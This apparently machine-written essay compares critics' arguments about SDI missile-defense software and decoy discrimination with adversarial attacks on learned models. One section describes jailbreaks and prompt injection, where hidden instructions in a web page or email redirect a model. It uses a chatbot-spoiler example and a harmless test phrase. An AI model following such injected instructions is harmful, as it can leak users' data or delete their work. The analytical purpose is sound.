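# Soviet countermeasures to missile defense software and adversarial attacks on machine learning: a comparison of two arguments

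## What SDI had to do, and what an attack on a learned model is

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research program on defense against nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. Within about two years, several scientists were arguing that nobody could ever have good reason to trust its software. The Soviet Union would choose the conditions the software faced in an attack, and it could choose conditions that no test had included. About three decades later, machine learning researchers began to report a similar-sounding problem, in which programs that do very well on ordinary inputs fail on inputs that somebody has chosen to make them fail. The two literatures share almost no vocabulary, so this section introduces them separately.

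### The goal, and the disagreement about it

In his televised *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked the scientists who had built nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete". He ordered a long-term research program whose ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from strategic nuclear missiles, the long-range missiles that each superpower could fire at the other. He warned that the work would take years, probably decades, that it might not succeed before the end of the century, and that there would be failures.

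How much protection the program had to deliver remained in dispute. *SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, recorded that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of the research, had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield against an unconstrained Soviet threat. The SDIO held that Reagan had not adopted it either, but Reagan said in August 1986 that the research aimed at "protecting people, not missiles". By then the SDIO planned to proceed in stages. An initial system would only make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out, a later one would deny them many of their targets, and the final stage would eliminate the threat.

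Defending missile silos is a very different job from defending the whole country, as the physicists Hans Bethe, Richard Garwin, Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall explained in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984). A defense of silos can let many warheads through and still succeed, because enough missiles survive to retaliate. A handful of warheads can devastate a large city, so a defense of the whole country would have to stop virtually all of the 10,000 or so that each side could then commit to a major attack. The four physicists took the president at his word and judged the program by this stricter standard. Some of the disagreement over whether SDI could work was about which standard it had to meet.

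### Four phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts for most of its 25-to-30-minute flight. Bethe and colleagues divide the flight into four phases.

The boost phase is the part of a missile's flight when its rocket engines are burning. For the missiles of the early 1980s, it lasted three to five minutes and ended above the atmosphere, at 300 to 400 kilometers. During this phase the missile is a large, fragile target, and infrared sensors can detect its bright flame from thousands of kilometers away.

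In the post-boost phase, a small maneuvering carrier called the "bus" releases the warheads one at a time on slightly different paths. It can also release penetration aids, which help the warheads get past a defense. These include decoys (objects built to look like warheads to a sensor) and clouds of radar-reflecting wire. On the American MX missile, which carried ten warheads, this phase ended about eleven minutes after launch.

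During midcourse, everything the missile has released coasts through space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this phase at 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the objects re-enter the atmosphere at about 100 kilometers, and it lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows the light decoys far more than the heavy warheads, so the defense can tell them apart.

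The defense can easily tell targets apart only in the short phases of flight. During boost, each missile is a single rocket with a single flame, and in the last minute, the air separates decoys from warheads. But a defense of cities could not wait for the last minute, since a warhead can do terrible damage from high altitude and its designers could set it to explode on interception. Bethe and colleagues also expected boost to last less than 100 seconds by the time any defense was ready, because the Soviet Union could build faster-burning rockets. Every missile that got through boost would become what they called a "threat cloud".

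### The software's jobs

The battle-management software was to link the sensors to the weapons by tracking objects, picking out warheads, assigning weapons and assessing kills. The best-known account of what it had to do comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. He resigned from the SDIO's panel on computing for battle management on June 28, 1985, and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter. The essays appeared together as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

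Parnas starts from Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and lists the functions needed to achieve it. The software would have to give rapid and reliable warning of an attack, then determine its source, its likely targets and the missiles' trajectories. It would have to coordinate interception in the boost, midcourse and terminal phases, including assigning targets to sensors and weapons. It would also have to tell decoys from warheads, control each weapon in detail, and check after every shot whether the target had been destroyed. There would be so little time that people could hardly help, and Bethe and colleagues noted that even the boost-phase part of this sequence would have to run automatically.

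Telling decoys from warheads is one of eight tasks, but a mistake there leads to errors in the others. Weapons are assigned to the wrong objects, interceptors run out, and the system may count a burst decoy balloon as a destroyed warhead.

### Why midcourse sorting is hard

Engineers call this sorting "discrimination." JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, defined it in a 2010 report, whose summary the Federation of American Scientists quoted after its release in 2016. It means distinguishing lethal re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) from the harmless objects that travel with them. Some of these objects are deliberate decoys, but others are left over from the launch, such as the last rocket stage and fuel tanks, so the defense has to discriminate even when the attacker is not trying to fool it.

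This is a classification task. For each object, the system takes some measurements and attaches a label, "warhead" or "not a warhead". The task is so hard in midcourse because the objects are traveling through a near-vacuum. A balloon and a warhead that leave the bus together follow the same path however much their weights differ, so their motion does not reveal the difference in weight, which is the most telling one. The system has to rely on how an object reflects radar and how it looks in infrared or visible light, which the attacker largely controls. The American Physical Society study group adds that a warhead is only about a meter long, that it can look much like other parts of the missile, and that the defense is unlikely to have detailed information about the decoys beforehand.

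Bethe and colleagues estimated that each bus could carry as many as 100 empty balloons weighing 100 grams each, ten kilograms in all, and that a full Soviet attack might involve 1,400 land-based missiles. If a sizable fraction of the missiles survived the boost phase, the midcourse defense would face hundreds of thousands of objects. A classifier can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Here, treating every doubtful object as a warhead would use up the interceptors, while treating doubtful objects as decoys would let warheads through to cities.

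Telling warheads from decoys is still difficult after four decades of work. The American Physical Society group considered a much weaker opponent, North Korea, launching one missile or ten, and still expected the problem to remain unsolved. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judges in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* that the present ground-based system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The two judgments are compatible because DOT&E's covers only simple countermeasures.

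### The critics

Parnas wrote as an insider with no record of opposing defense work, and he said his conclusions did not rest on politics. His central claim was that software nobody could test under realistic conditions could not earn the confidence Reagan's goal required. One of his eight essays explains why he did not expect research in artificial intelligence to help. Herbert Lin, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had similar doubts. An early draft of Lin (1985), *Software for ballistic missile defense*, had circulated under a title that asked whether the problem was insoluble. His December 1985 article in Scientific American, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, carried the warning that reliable software for the purpose "may be impossible".

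Bethe, Garwin, Gottfried and Kendall came to the subject from physics and arms control, and their 1984 article is mostly about weapons, orbits and countermeasures, with little on programming. They wrote it as associates of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Bethe and Garwin had already argued in print against an earlier generation of missile defenses in 1968.

The Committee of Soviet Scientists belonged to the side that SDI was meant to defend against. Soviet scientists founded it in May 1983 under the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov as chairman. A working group under Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's space research institute, and the arms-control specialist Andrei Kokoshin produced a technical critique of space-based defenses. A summary in English appeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear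 Winter* (1984). The group estimated that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. The committee later made its case in a book, *Weaponry in space*, which argued that nobody could regard SDI as purely defensive.

The estimates in the Soviet critique are probably best read as those of competent outsiders with an obvious interest in the answer, not as a statement of what the Soviet Union would actually have done. Frank von Hippel, the American physicist who introduced the summary, noted that the calculations started from basic physics and cited Western journals, and he found no sign that the group had drawn on Soviet military research. He also thought it wrong to dismiss the committee as a propaganda vehicle.

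SDIO officials disagreed with the critics, saying that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. The Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel included Parnas, Garwin and people from the defense industry, took a position closer to the critics'. It saw a significant probability of catastrophic failure, which it defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance, the first time the system was used in a real war.

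### Learned models

In today's American system, the interceptor's final stage compares what its infrared sensor detects with information that engineers stored in advance about how a warhead should look. A learned model instead gets its criteria from training, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to fit data.

A program can be trained to sort tomatoes into ripe and unripe from two measurements, redness and softness. Its makers measure thousands of tomatoes and have a person label each one. These labeled examples are the training data. The training procedure goes through them repeatedly, adjusting the program's parameters to bring its answers closer to the labels. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. If each tomato is a point on a graph, with redness on one axis and softness on the other, the classifier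 amounts to a line across the graph, called the decision boundary. Points on one side are classified as "ripe" and points on the other as "unripe".

Photographs work the same way, but the space has too many dimensions to draw. A small color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the decision boundary is a complicated surface running through that space. Training determines where the surface lies near the training examples, and its position elsewhere is largely a by-product.

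To measure the classifier's accuracy, its makers keep some labeled examples, called test data, out of training and count the errors it makes on them. A score of 99 percent is good evidence about new inputs that arrive in the same way as the test data did, but much weaker evidence about inputs that an attacker has searched for.

A language model is a learned model that produces text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training shapes how it answers and teaches it to refuse some requests. The developer supplies examples of requests the model should turn down, and the procedure adjusts the parameters until the model is likely to refuse such requests. Developers often put separate filters around the model as well. The trained refusal itself is a tendency fitted to examples, and, as with the ripe tomatoes, there is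 a boundary somewhere between the requests the model refuses and those it answers.

### Three ways to choose an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a learned model err. If *f* is the classifier and *x* is an input whose correct label is *y*, the attacker looks for a changed input *x* + *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*. In work on images, the attacker usually has to keep the change *δ* below some small limit, so that a person would still label the picture *y*. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels in a photograph of a cat too slightly for a viewer to notice, but enough that the classifier labels it "toaster".

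With language models the error takes other forms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two of them by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user defeats the developer's intentions by getting the model to do what the developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a bookshop trains its chatbot not to give away the endings of detective novels, a customer who rephrases a question until the chatbot names the murderer has jailbroken it.

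In a prompt injection, the victim is the user. A third party hides instructions in material that the model will process for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's request. In one harmless test, which Nasr and colleagues adopted from earlier work, the attack succeeds if the model prints a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. If the model can also send messages or change files, the same kind of attack can leak private data or delete someone's work.

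A missile defense system and a learned model under attack both have to respond to inputs that an opponent selects, and the people who test them beforehand have to guess what those inputs will be. But programmers would have written SDI's software largely by hand, and no Soviet planner could have tried an attack on it before the war, whereas anyone with an account can try a hundred phrasings on a chatbot in an afternoon. The question is whether the two fields share an argument, with the same premises leading to the same conclusion, or only resemble each other. If they share the argument, the record of broken defenses in machine learning is relevant to missile defense, and the old debate about decoys is useful to people who build language models. If one of the premises holds in only one of the fields, neither record settles much about the other.

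## The critics' argument that a thinking opponent defeats a fixed defense

None of the critics wrote the argument out as a list. Parnas came closest. His essay on why the SDI software would be untrustworthy names six characteristics of that software and draws an implication from each, but it mixes facts about the opponent with facts about size and deadlines. Bethe and colleagues and the Office of Technology Assessment supply parts that he leaves out. Put together, the argument has five premises:

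1. To write the software, programmers have to assume things about the targets it will meet.
2. The opponent decides what those targets are like, and can change some of their properties on the day of battle.
3. The opponent makes these choices after learning how the defense works.
4. The defenders cannot test the system under realistic conditions before the battle.
5. Nobody can repair the software during the battle.

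The countermeasure argument concludes that defenders have no good reason to be confident in a fixed defense, meaning one whose behavior does not change between the opponent's choice of attack and the outcome. A fixed defense can still react to what its sensors pick up. SDI's computers would have tracked whatever objects appeared and assigned weapons to them, but by rules that programmers had set beforehand.

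### Who asserted which premise

Parnas states outright that the software depends on assumptions about enemy weapons. Programmers use what they know of those weapons to choose the rules for recognizing a target, how often to take a sensor reading, and how to filter out noise. They cannot write the program without making these choices.

Bethe and colleagues give an example but do not generalize from it. A laser weapon would have to hold its beam on one spot of a rising booster for at least several seconds, while the booster traveled tens of kilometers. Infrared sensors detect the flame, but the beam has to hit the rocket's body several meters above it, so an algorithm stored in the weapon's computer would have to calculate the aim point from the flame to within a fraction of a meter. Any such algorithm depends on an assumption about how the visible flame and the rocket's body are related. A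 Soviet engineer could disrupt that relation with additives released from different nozzles at random, or with a hollow skirt around the booster that hid varying parts of the flame.

Assessments by the military's own advisers show the same dependence on guesses about the enemy. A panel of the Army Science Board wrote that the first version of the system would tell warheads from decoys by "hoped-for detectable differences" among the objects in a presumed threat.

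Parnas also said explicitly that the opponent sets these properties. He expected "subtle but fatal errors" in software whose authors knew that the enemy could change the targets on the day of battle. He thought the opponent could affect much more than the targets' appearance. Countermeasures could disrupt the links between computers and destroy sensors or weapons, so the designers could not know which parts of their own system would be working. The opponent would also influence the computing load, since the number of tasks depends on the targets. Programmers of systems with strict deadlines usually plan for the heaviest load they expect, but Parnas said that nobody could predict even this worst case with any confidence.

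Two of the three sources claim that the opponent chooses after learning how the defense works. Parnas does not; his enemy can change the targets but need not have studied the software. Bethe and colleagues expected the Soviet Union to see what kind of defense was coming and redesign its missiles, for example with boosters that burned out sooner. For that, Soviet planners needed only the general idea of the American system, which was public. The stronger form of the claim comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, which lists, in a discussion of computer security, the danger that an opponent might learn the algorithms inside a weapon's computer and devise ways around the tactics built into them. It treats this as a breach that might happen, and the stronger claim is probably best read that way too.

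A defense's failure rate against random attacks does not predict how it will perform against an opponent who knows its design. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that researchers could estimate a program's failure rate with high confidence, provided they could describe its inputs statistically. If one possible attack in 10,000 would defeat a defense completely, and attacks arrived at random, the defense would stop 9,999 out of 10,000. An opponent who knows which attack is the exception will use that one, and the defense will fail.

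All three sources say that realistic testing is impossible or close to it. Parnas compares SDI with military aircraft. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires extensive ground tests and then flights under near-battle conditions, and bugs still show up in combat. Bethe and colleagues call realistic testing of the whole system "obviously impossible" and expect the defenders to rely largely on computer simulation. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that a useful simulation would have to reproduce the enemy's countermeasures, whose type and extent would stay unknown until war broke out.

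This premise contains two separate obstacles to testing. Nobody can stage a nuclear war for practice, and nobody knows what the opponent will send, because the opponent is free to choose. Even a full-scale rehearsal with nuclear explosions would remove only the first obstacle, since the testers would still be shooting at their own guess about the attack.

The premise about repair draws on Parnas's view that software only becomes reliable through changes made in the field. He recalls the US military flying programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He argues that a war lasting minutes would leave no time for such changes. Reginald Adams, a US Air Force captain who surveyed the dispute for a master's degree, makes the same point in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*.

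This account of how software improves is fairly uncontroversial. Halpern, who objects to Parnas's low opinion of software in general, says that systems usually become very dependable after some real-world use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, which is critical of missile defense, goes further and argues that software can only become reliable by being used and corrected. These writers disagree about much else, but on either view SDI's battle software would have had no such period of use.

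| Premise | Parnas | Bethe and colleagues | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers must assume things about the targets | Stated | Implied by examples | Implied by its account of testing |
| The opponent sets and can change the targets' properties | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| The opponent chooses after learning how the defense works | Not stated | Stated for the general type of defense | Raised as a security risk |
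| No realistic test is possible beforehand | Stated | Stated | Stated for battle conditions |
| No repair is possible during the battle | Stated | Implied: the boost-phase sequence must be automatic | Stated |

### Why perfect programming would not help

Most of what the critics wrote about SDI's software concerned ordinary programming mistakes, a complaint that is easily confused with the countermeasure argument. It is strong in its own right. Adams reports an official estimate of 10 million lines of code in 1983, which some analysts later raised to more than 40 million. In a letter quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, engineers who maintained the AT&T telephone network told Congress that new software there had about one error per thousand lines when it first went into service. At that rate, 10 million lines would start out with about 10,000 errors.

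Those errors would be in the program even if the attackers had never heard of the defense, or if the targets were meteors. The countermeasure argument does not depend on programming errors.

A specification is the written statement of what a program should do. A perfect program responds acceptably in every situation its specification covers, but the opponent chooses the situation and can look for one that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose the specification for the laser weapon tells it to aim four meters above the brightest point of the flame. If a moving skirt changes which part of the flame is visible, the program still finds the brightest point and aims four meters above it, but the beam misses the rocket. A programmer could check every line of the program afterwards and find no errors.

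The Office of Technology Assessment distinguishes between these cases. Its list of causes of software failure has separate entries for situations the programmers did not foresee, misunderstandings of the problem, and mistakes in turning a solution into code. The office also defines correct software as software that satisfies its specification, and by that definition the program that missed the rocket was correct.

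Unforeseen situations can arise without a clever enemy. Adams asks how the software should treat a missile that is not Soviet, or a Soviet missile heading for East Germany, and even a careful designer might overlook either case. An opponent makes the problem worse by looking for the cases the designer overlooked.

Parnas is less consistent in separating programming errors from wrong assumptions. He predicts "subtle but fatal errors" from wrong assumptions about the enemy, though a perfect programmer working from those assumptions would produce the same errors. Elsewhere he does make the distinction, writing that one of SDI's basic problems is that nobody has the information to write specifications that people could trust, and that a program might satisfy its specification while the specification was wrong or incomplete. In a later letter, which the Office of Technology Assessment quotes,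 he dismisses error counts as "excellent diversions" and says that a low error rate would not make the system effective.

The two problems also make each other worse. Each new Soviet countermeasure would force American programmers to change the software, and changes introduce errors. Adams cites estimates that a programmer who fixes one error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that Soviet decisions would partly determine the pace of these changes, but that the software would probably have to stay nearly unchanged for a period to pass realistic peacetime tests. An opponent could therefore keep the software from maturing without finding any flaws in it.

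### Failures that come together

A defense does not have to work perfectly if it can keep working after losing some of its parts. Engineers call software "fail-soft" if its performance declines gradually when something breaks. SDI's supporters could hope for a system that would stop only somewhat fewer missiles after losing a few satellites.

Parnas accepted that there had been real progress on fail-soft software, but he had seen it succeed only under four conditions, and he said SDI met none of them. The conditions were that engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, that component failures were unlikely and statistically independent, that the system had spare capacity, and that missing a deadline did no lasting harm.

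Independence does most of the work in ordinary backup systems. Take three relay stations, any one of which can carry all of a system's messages, and suppose that each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that an opponent has a way of jamming this model of relay, and that the method has an even chance of working. If it works on one it works on all of them, so the chance of losing all three is about one in two. Adding a fourth relay of the same kind would make the system a hundred times safer against independent failures and would make almost no difference against the jammer. In general, *n* backups that each fail with probability *p* all fail together with probability *p*ⁿ if they are independent. If a common cause strikes with probability *q* and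 takes out every one of them, the chance of losing everything is at least *q*, however large *n* is.

Bethe and colleagues describe several ways an opponent could make many parts of a defense fail from a single cause. An opponent could park space mines, which are satellites that explode on command, beside a large number of defensive satellites and set them off together. Submarines could fire nuclear missiles ahead of the main attack, and the explosions in the atmosphere could disturb the air enough to cripple an entire defense that relied on ground-based lasers. A designer who calculated the chance of losing each satellite or laser separately would learn very little about the chance of losing them all at once.

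A thinking opponent also makes past experience a poor guide to future failures. Engineers know how often a pump or a circuit fails because they have watched many of them fail. There was no record of Soviet attacks on a space-based defense, and the Soviets could have used such a record to avoid repeating earlier attacks. Even without an opponent, designers can prepare for the wrong failures. The builders of SAFEGUARD, an American missile defense system of the 1970s, took fault tolerance seriously from the start, but tests of the prototype showed that they had prepared for the wrong faults. They fixed this in a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the operational code, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but SDI's programmers would not have had that much time.

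The other two conditions, spare computing capacity and flexible deadlines, are also hard to meet. An opponent can use up the spare capacity by sending more objects, and the deadlines are fixed because a missile cannot be intercepted in its boost phase once that phase has ended.

Copies of a program also do not fail independently, even without an enemy, because they contain the same mistakes. A backup copy therefore fails in exactly the conditions that defeated the original, and an opponent can create those conditions.

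Parnas is still reporting experience, since he says only that he had *seen* no success outside the four conditions. A designer could use relays of different makes, locations and frequencies, so that no single method of jamming would work on all of them. This would restore some independence, because the opponent would need several methods that worked at the same time. An attacker therefore removes independence only to the extent that the parts share a weakness. But the designer has to work out beforehand which weaknesses they share, and that takes the same foresight about the enemy that was missing to begin with.

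### "It will fail" and "nobody can trust it"

The critics drew two conclusions, sometimes in the same article. The strong conclusion is that the defense will fail. The weak conclusion is that nobody can have good reason to trust it, though it might work. For example, a bridge built without calculations and never tested under load may stand for a century, but the first driver to cross it has no good reason to believe it will hold.

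Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave one of the plainest statements of the strong conclusion when he told a congressional committee that "any defensive system can be overcome with proliferation and decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys." Bethe and colleagues, who quote him, argue for both conclusions. They predict that the midcourse defense would be "overwhelmed" unless the boost-phase defense had drastically thinned out the attack. They also say that the system's reliability would remain "a mystery until the fateful moment", which leaves open the possibility that it would work.

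Parnas argues for the weak conclusion, that the builders could not know whether they had succeeded. His essay on the system's characteristics ends with the statement that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." This claim would still hold if the system happened to work.

Some of Parnas's other sentences sound stronger. He says that many computer scientists believe such systems "cannot be built", and that he could not do the job himself even with all the resources he wanted. But he took Reagan's goal to require a system in which people could have extremely high confidence. A system that nobody can trust fails to meet that requirement, even if it would have shot down every missile. On this reading, Parnas means that a *trustworthy* defense cannot be built, and the weak conclusion about the software is enough to show that the president's goal is out of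 reach.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Parnas and his opponents comes from the difference between building the software and knowing that it would work. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who had written a well-known book on large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing techniques could not produce the software SDI needed. The Eastport Study Group, which advised the SDIO on computing, thought a suitable system design and heavy use of simulation would make the task manageable. Someone could accept Brooks's statement and still ask, with Parnas, how anybody would know that the builders had succeeded.

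Lin's position is harder to classify. The warning printed with his Scientific American article, that reliable software "may be impossible", is about the software rather than anyone's confidence in it. That makes it closer in kind to the strong conclusion, though the "may" makes it much more cautious. The Office of Technology Assessment instead gave a rough probability of catastrophic failure, based more on the history of large programs than on the opponent's cleverness.

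### Which premises each conclusion needs

The weak conclusion depends on the two premises about testing and repair. If the defenders could test the defense against the actual attack, they would learn whether it worked. If the war consisted of many small raids over several years, they could lose the first few, fix the software, and come to trust it much as telephone engineers came to trust their network.

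However, the lack of a full test does not by itself make a system untrustworthy. SDIO officials pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defense system without complete system testing. The Minuteman example is a fair reply to the claim that no system can be trusted until it has been tested as a whole. But a missile's guidance mostly has to deal with gravity, the atmosphere and its own engines, which do not change in response to the design, so its engineers can learn a lot from testing the parts. Engineers learn much less from such tests when an opponent sets the conditions.

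Parnas reaches the weak conclusion without assuming that the opponent knows the design. His argument needs only the premise that the defenders do not know what the opponent will do. But if the opponent does know the design, the defenders lose one possible reply. Against an opponent who did not know it, they could list the plausible attacks, estimate how likely each one was, and work out their overall chances. An opponent who knows the design will probably choose the attacks that the defense handles worst, and every improvement to the defense changes which attacks those are.

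The weak conclusion does not even require an opponent. A huge, novel program that nobody can test realistically or repair in use does not deserve much trust, whatever it is for. In his summary, Parnas cites the extreme demands on the system and the inability to test it, but does not mention the enemy. In his argument, the opponent adds a source of failure that better programming could not remove.

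The weak conclusion is fatal to a plan to stop relying on the threat of retaliation, but less obviously fatal to the SDIO's first stage, which was only meant to make Soviet planners less certain of success. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Soviet Union would also have had trouble judging how dependable the software was, and that an American government might decide that software that passed every peacetime test was good enough for deterrence. If deterrence held, nobody would find out whether the software worked. Bethe and colleagues expected this uncertainty to backfire, because Soviet planners would assume that the defense worked better than it did and build more missiles to be safe.

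The strong conclusion needs different premises. It depends on the opponent either knowing enough about the design to pick a winning attack or getting lucky, and on the defenders being unable to adapt in time. It does not depend on testing being impossible, since a defense that had passed a thousand tests would still fail against a winning attack that the tests left out.

The argument also assumes, beyond its five premises, that a winning attack exists and that the opponent can build it. The program may happen to respond well to a situation outside its specification, or the only attacks that would defeat it may be too heavy for a missile to carry. DeLauer and Bethe and colleagues thought they could name attacks that were cheap, light and effective. Whether they were right depends on what a sensor can measure about a warhead and a balloon in space, and no general argument about software can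 settle that.

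## How decoys defeat a sensor that must pick out warheads

A midcourse defense has only a few measurements of each object. Infrared sensors record how bright it is at several wavelengths, radars record how strongly it reflects, and both can track how it spins or wobbles. Each object is a point on a graph of these measurements, and the defense has to draw a boundary between warheads and decoys, while the attacker chooses the objects and wants the sorting to fail.

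The attacker can remove every difference between a decoy and a warhead except weight, because a decoy as heavy as a warhead would take up a warhead's place on the missile. In *Exoatmospheric Ballistic Missile Defense* (1983), Eric Kintner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assumed a warhead of about 1,000 kilograms and decoys of about 10 kilograms each. In 1981, before Reagan announced SDI, he had begun studying a proposal to defend American missile silos with rockets that would strike warheads above the atmosphere. He expected SDI's more exotic weapons to face the same problem of telling warheads from decoys.

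### Inferring weight from heat

Sensors cannot weigh an object in space, so the designers planned to infer its weight from how fast its temperature changes. A warmer object gives off relatively more of its infrared radiation at short wavelengths, so comparing its brightness at two or more wavelengths gives an estimate of its temperature, and repeated readings show how fast that temperature is changing. Heavy objects usually warm and cool slowly. If a group of objects passes into the Earth's shadow, the light decoys should cool quickly and the warheads should hardly cool at all.

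Kintner found several weaknesses in this inference. A block of metal weighs much more than the same volume of water but stores much less heat, so heat capacity is only a rough guide to weight. The sensor can measure only the surface temperature, which may not follow the temperature inside. The attacker may also be able to time the launch so that nothing crosses the edge of the shadow while the sensors are taking measurements.

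Supporters of the system said that measuring at three wavelengths made it immune to deception, and that its sorting programs had already defeated decoys in tests. They published no details of the decoys or the programs.

### Three totals, and many ways to reach them

Kintner's main objection starts from the sensor's inability to make out an object's shape. At the wavelengths it uses, a telescope half a meter across shows a one-meter warhead as a single point of light beyond about 50 kilometers, and the sensor probes in the proposed system would probably watch from more than 1,000 kilometers away. An interceptor's smaller telescope could make out the warhead's shape only from about 10 kilometers, roughly one second before the collision. The defense therefore has to pick out warheads while every object is still a point, using only each point's total brightness in three wavebands.

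Many parts of an object's surface contribute to those totals. If the surface has *n* parts, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the brightness of part *i* in waveband *j*, the sensor records only the sums

*B*ⱼ = *b*₁ⱼ + *b*₂ⱼ + … + *b*ₙⱼ, for *j* = 1, 2, 3.

A decoy has to match a warhead's three sums, but it can reach them in a completely different way. The attacker has only three equations to satisfy and can adjust many properties of the surface independently, so there will usually be many solutions. Kintner described the offense as having "many degrees of freedom". Similarly, a customs officer who knew only the weight, price and calorie count of a closed shopping bag couldn't tell what was in it, because many different bags could share those figures. A smuggler who knew which figures the officer expected could pack a bag to match.

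A fourth waveband would add one more equation, which the attacker could satisfy by adjusting one more property of the decoy. The decoy must also keep matching the warhead over time, since each new reading adds three more equations. But Kintner estimated that a probe scanning the sky for four minutes would glimpse each object only about a dozen times, for a total of about half a second.

The counting argument is limited because no part of a surface can emit a negative amount of radiation and each property can vary only within some range, so a lightweight decoy cannot reach every possible set of totals. The attacker can partly overcome this limit by changing the warhead's appearance too. Kintner expected Soviet designers to modify warheads and decoys together until they resembled each other, which would let them choose a set of totals that both could reach.

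Kintner argued that a matching decoy is possible in principle, but did not have one to show. Real objects in space turned out to be hard to predict. The Army Science Board (1989) panel, which reviewed the American discrimination program, found that infrared measurements of test objects had almost always disagreed with the best available model. A space experiment called Delta 181 had also failed to confirm laboratory results on hiding a warhead's heat. Such surprises hurt both sides, because the defense cannot say where to draw the boundary between warheads and decoys, and the attacker cannot be sure that a decoy will be classed as a warhead.

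### Masking, deception, overloading and anti-simulation

An attacker does not need to build a perfect copy of a warhead. The panel sorted penetration aids into those that mask, those that deceive and those that overload. It also discussed anti-simulation, a technique that attackers could apply to both warheads and decoys.

Masking hides whether a warhead is there. A cloud of radar-reflecting wire gives a strong return with or without a warhead inside, so the defense has no useful measurement to classify. The panel thought masking might be easier than making a decoy move and radiate like a warhead. SDI's planners had not treated masking as a main part of the threat, which the panel called a possibly important oversight.

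Deception puts decoys among the warheads on the graph, so the decoys must match the warheads most closely and need the most careful engineering. The panel expected a good replica to weigh 2 to 5 percent as much as a warhead. Kintner had assumed about 1 percent, so by the panel's estimate a missile would carry fewer replicas than he supposed.

Overloading works even if the boundary is in the right place. The attacker releases so many cheap objects, perhaps 100 balloons each time the bus releases a warhead, that the sensors and computers run out of time to examine them. The defense could reject each balloon if it had a few more seconds to examine it. Briefers assured the panel that the first SDI system would cope with that many objects. The panel advised checking that the objects in the briefers' computer models were as demanding to process as those in a real attack could be.

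Anti-simulation changes the warhead so that it looks like a decoy. For example, an attacker can enclose the warhead in a balloon and release it among similar balloons that hold no warhead. This is much less work than building decoys to match a bare warhead, because the balloons make very different objects look alike. Attackers can also make the warheads differ from one another, which spreads them over a larger region of the graph, so that cruder decoys fall inside it. Anti-simulation may also be easier to keep secret. The American Physical Society study group notes that an attacker might have to flight-test lookalike decoys to be sure of them, but might be able to test a balloon that encloses a warhead well enough on the ground, out of sight.

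### One index and a threshold

Kintner's appendix calculates how much imperfect sorting costs the defense. It assumes that the computer combines all the measurements of an object into a single number, which he calls an index. The defense picks a threshold and fires at everything on the warhead side of it. Measurements contain errors and objects vary, so the index values of the warheads form a bell curve, and those of the decoys form another. If the two curves have the same width, one quantity describes how well the defense can tell them apart:

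*K* = (distance between the centers of the two curves) / (standard deviation of either curve).

Suppose that the threshold lies *x* standard deviations from the center of the warheads' curve, on the side toward the decoys, and that Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *x*. Then

share of warheads flagged = Φ(*x*),

share of decoys flagged = Φ(*x* − *K*).

If *K* is zero, the curves coincide and the sensor flags the same share of warheads and decoys. If *K* is 2, a threshold that catches 87 percent of the warheads also flags 20 percent of the decoys. Reducing both missed warheads and flagged decoys at once requires a larger *K*.

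Kintner applied this to an attack on 1,000 American missile silos, with eight warheads aimed at each silo and five decoys per warhead. The defense tries to save 200 silos and concentrates on a subset of them. Its interceptors carry small homing rockets, called kill vehicles, that destroy their targets 90 percent of the time. A second defense near the ground has a fair chance of stopping one or two warheads per silo. In the table, the threshold is fixed and *K* varies. The last row applies the same formula to a value that Kintner did not tabulate.

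| Separation *K* | Warheads flagged | Decoys flagged | Kill vehicles needed to save 200 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 9% | 4,420 |
| 2.0 | 87% | 20% | 6,260 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 36% | 9,020 |
| 1.0 | 87% | 56% | about 12,300 |

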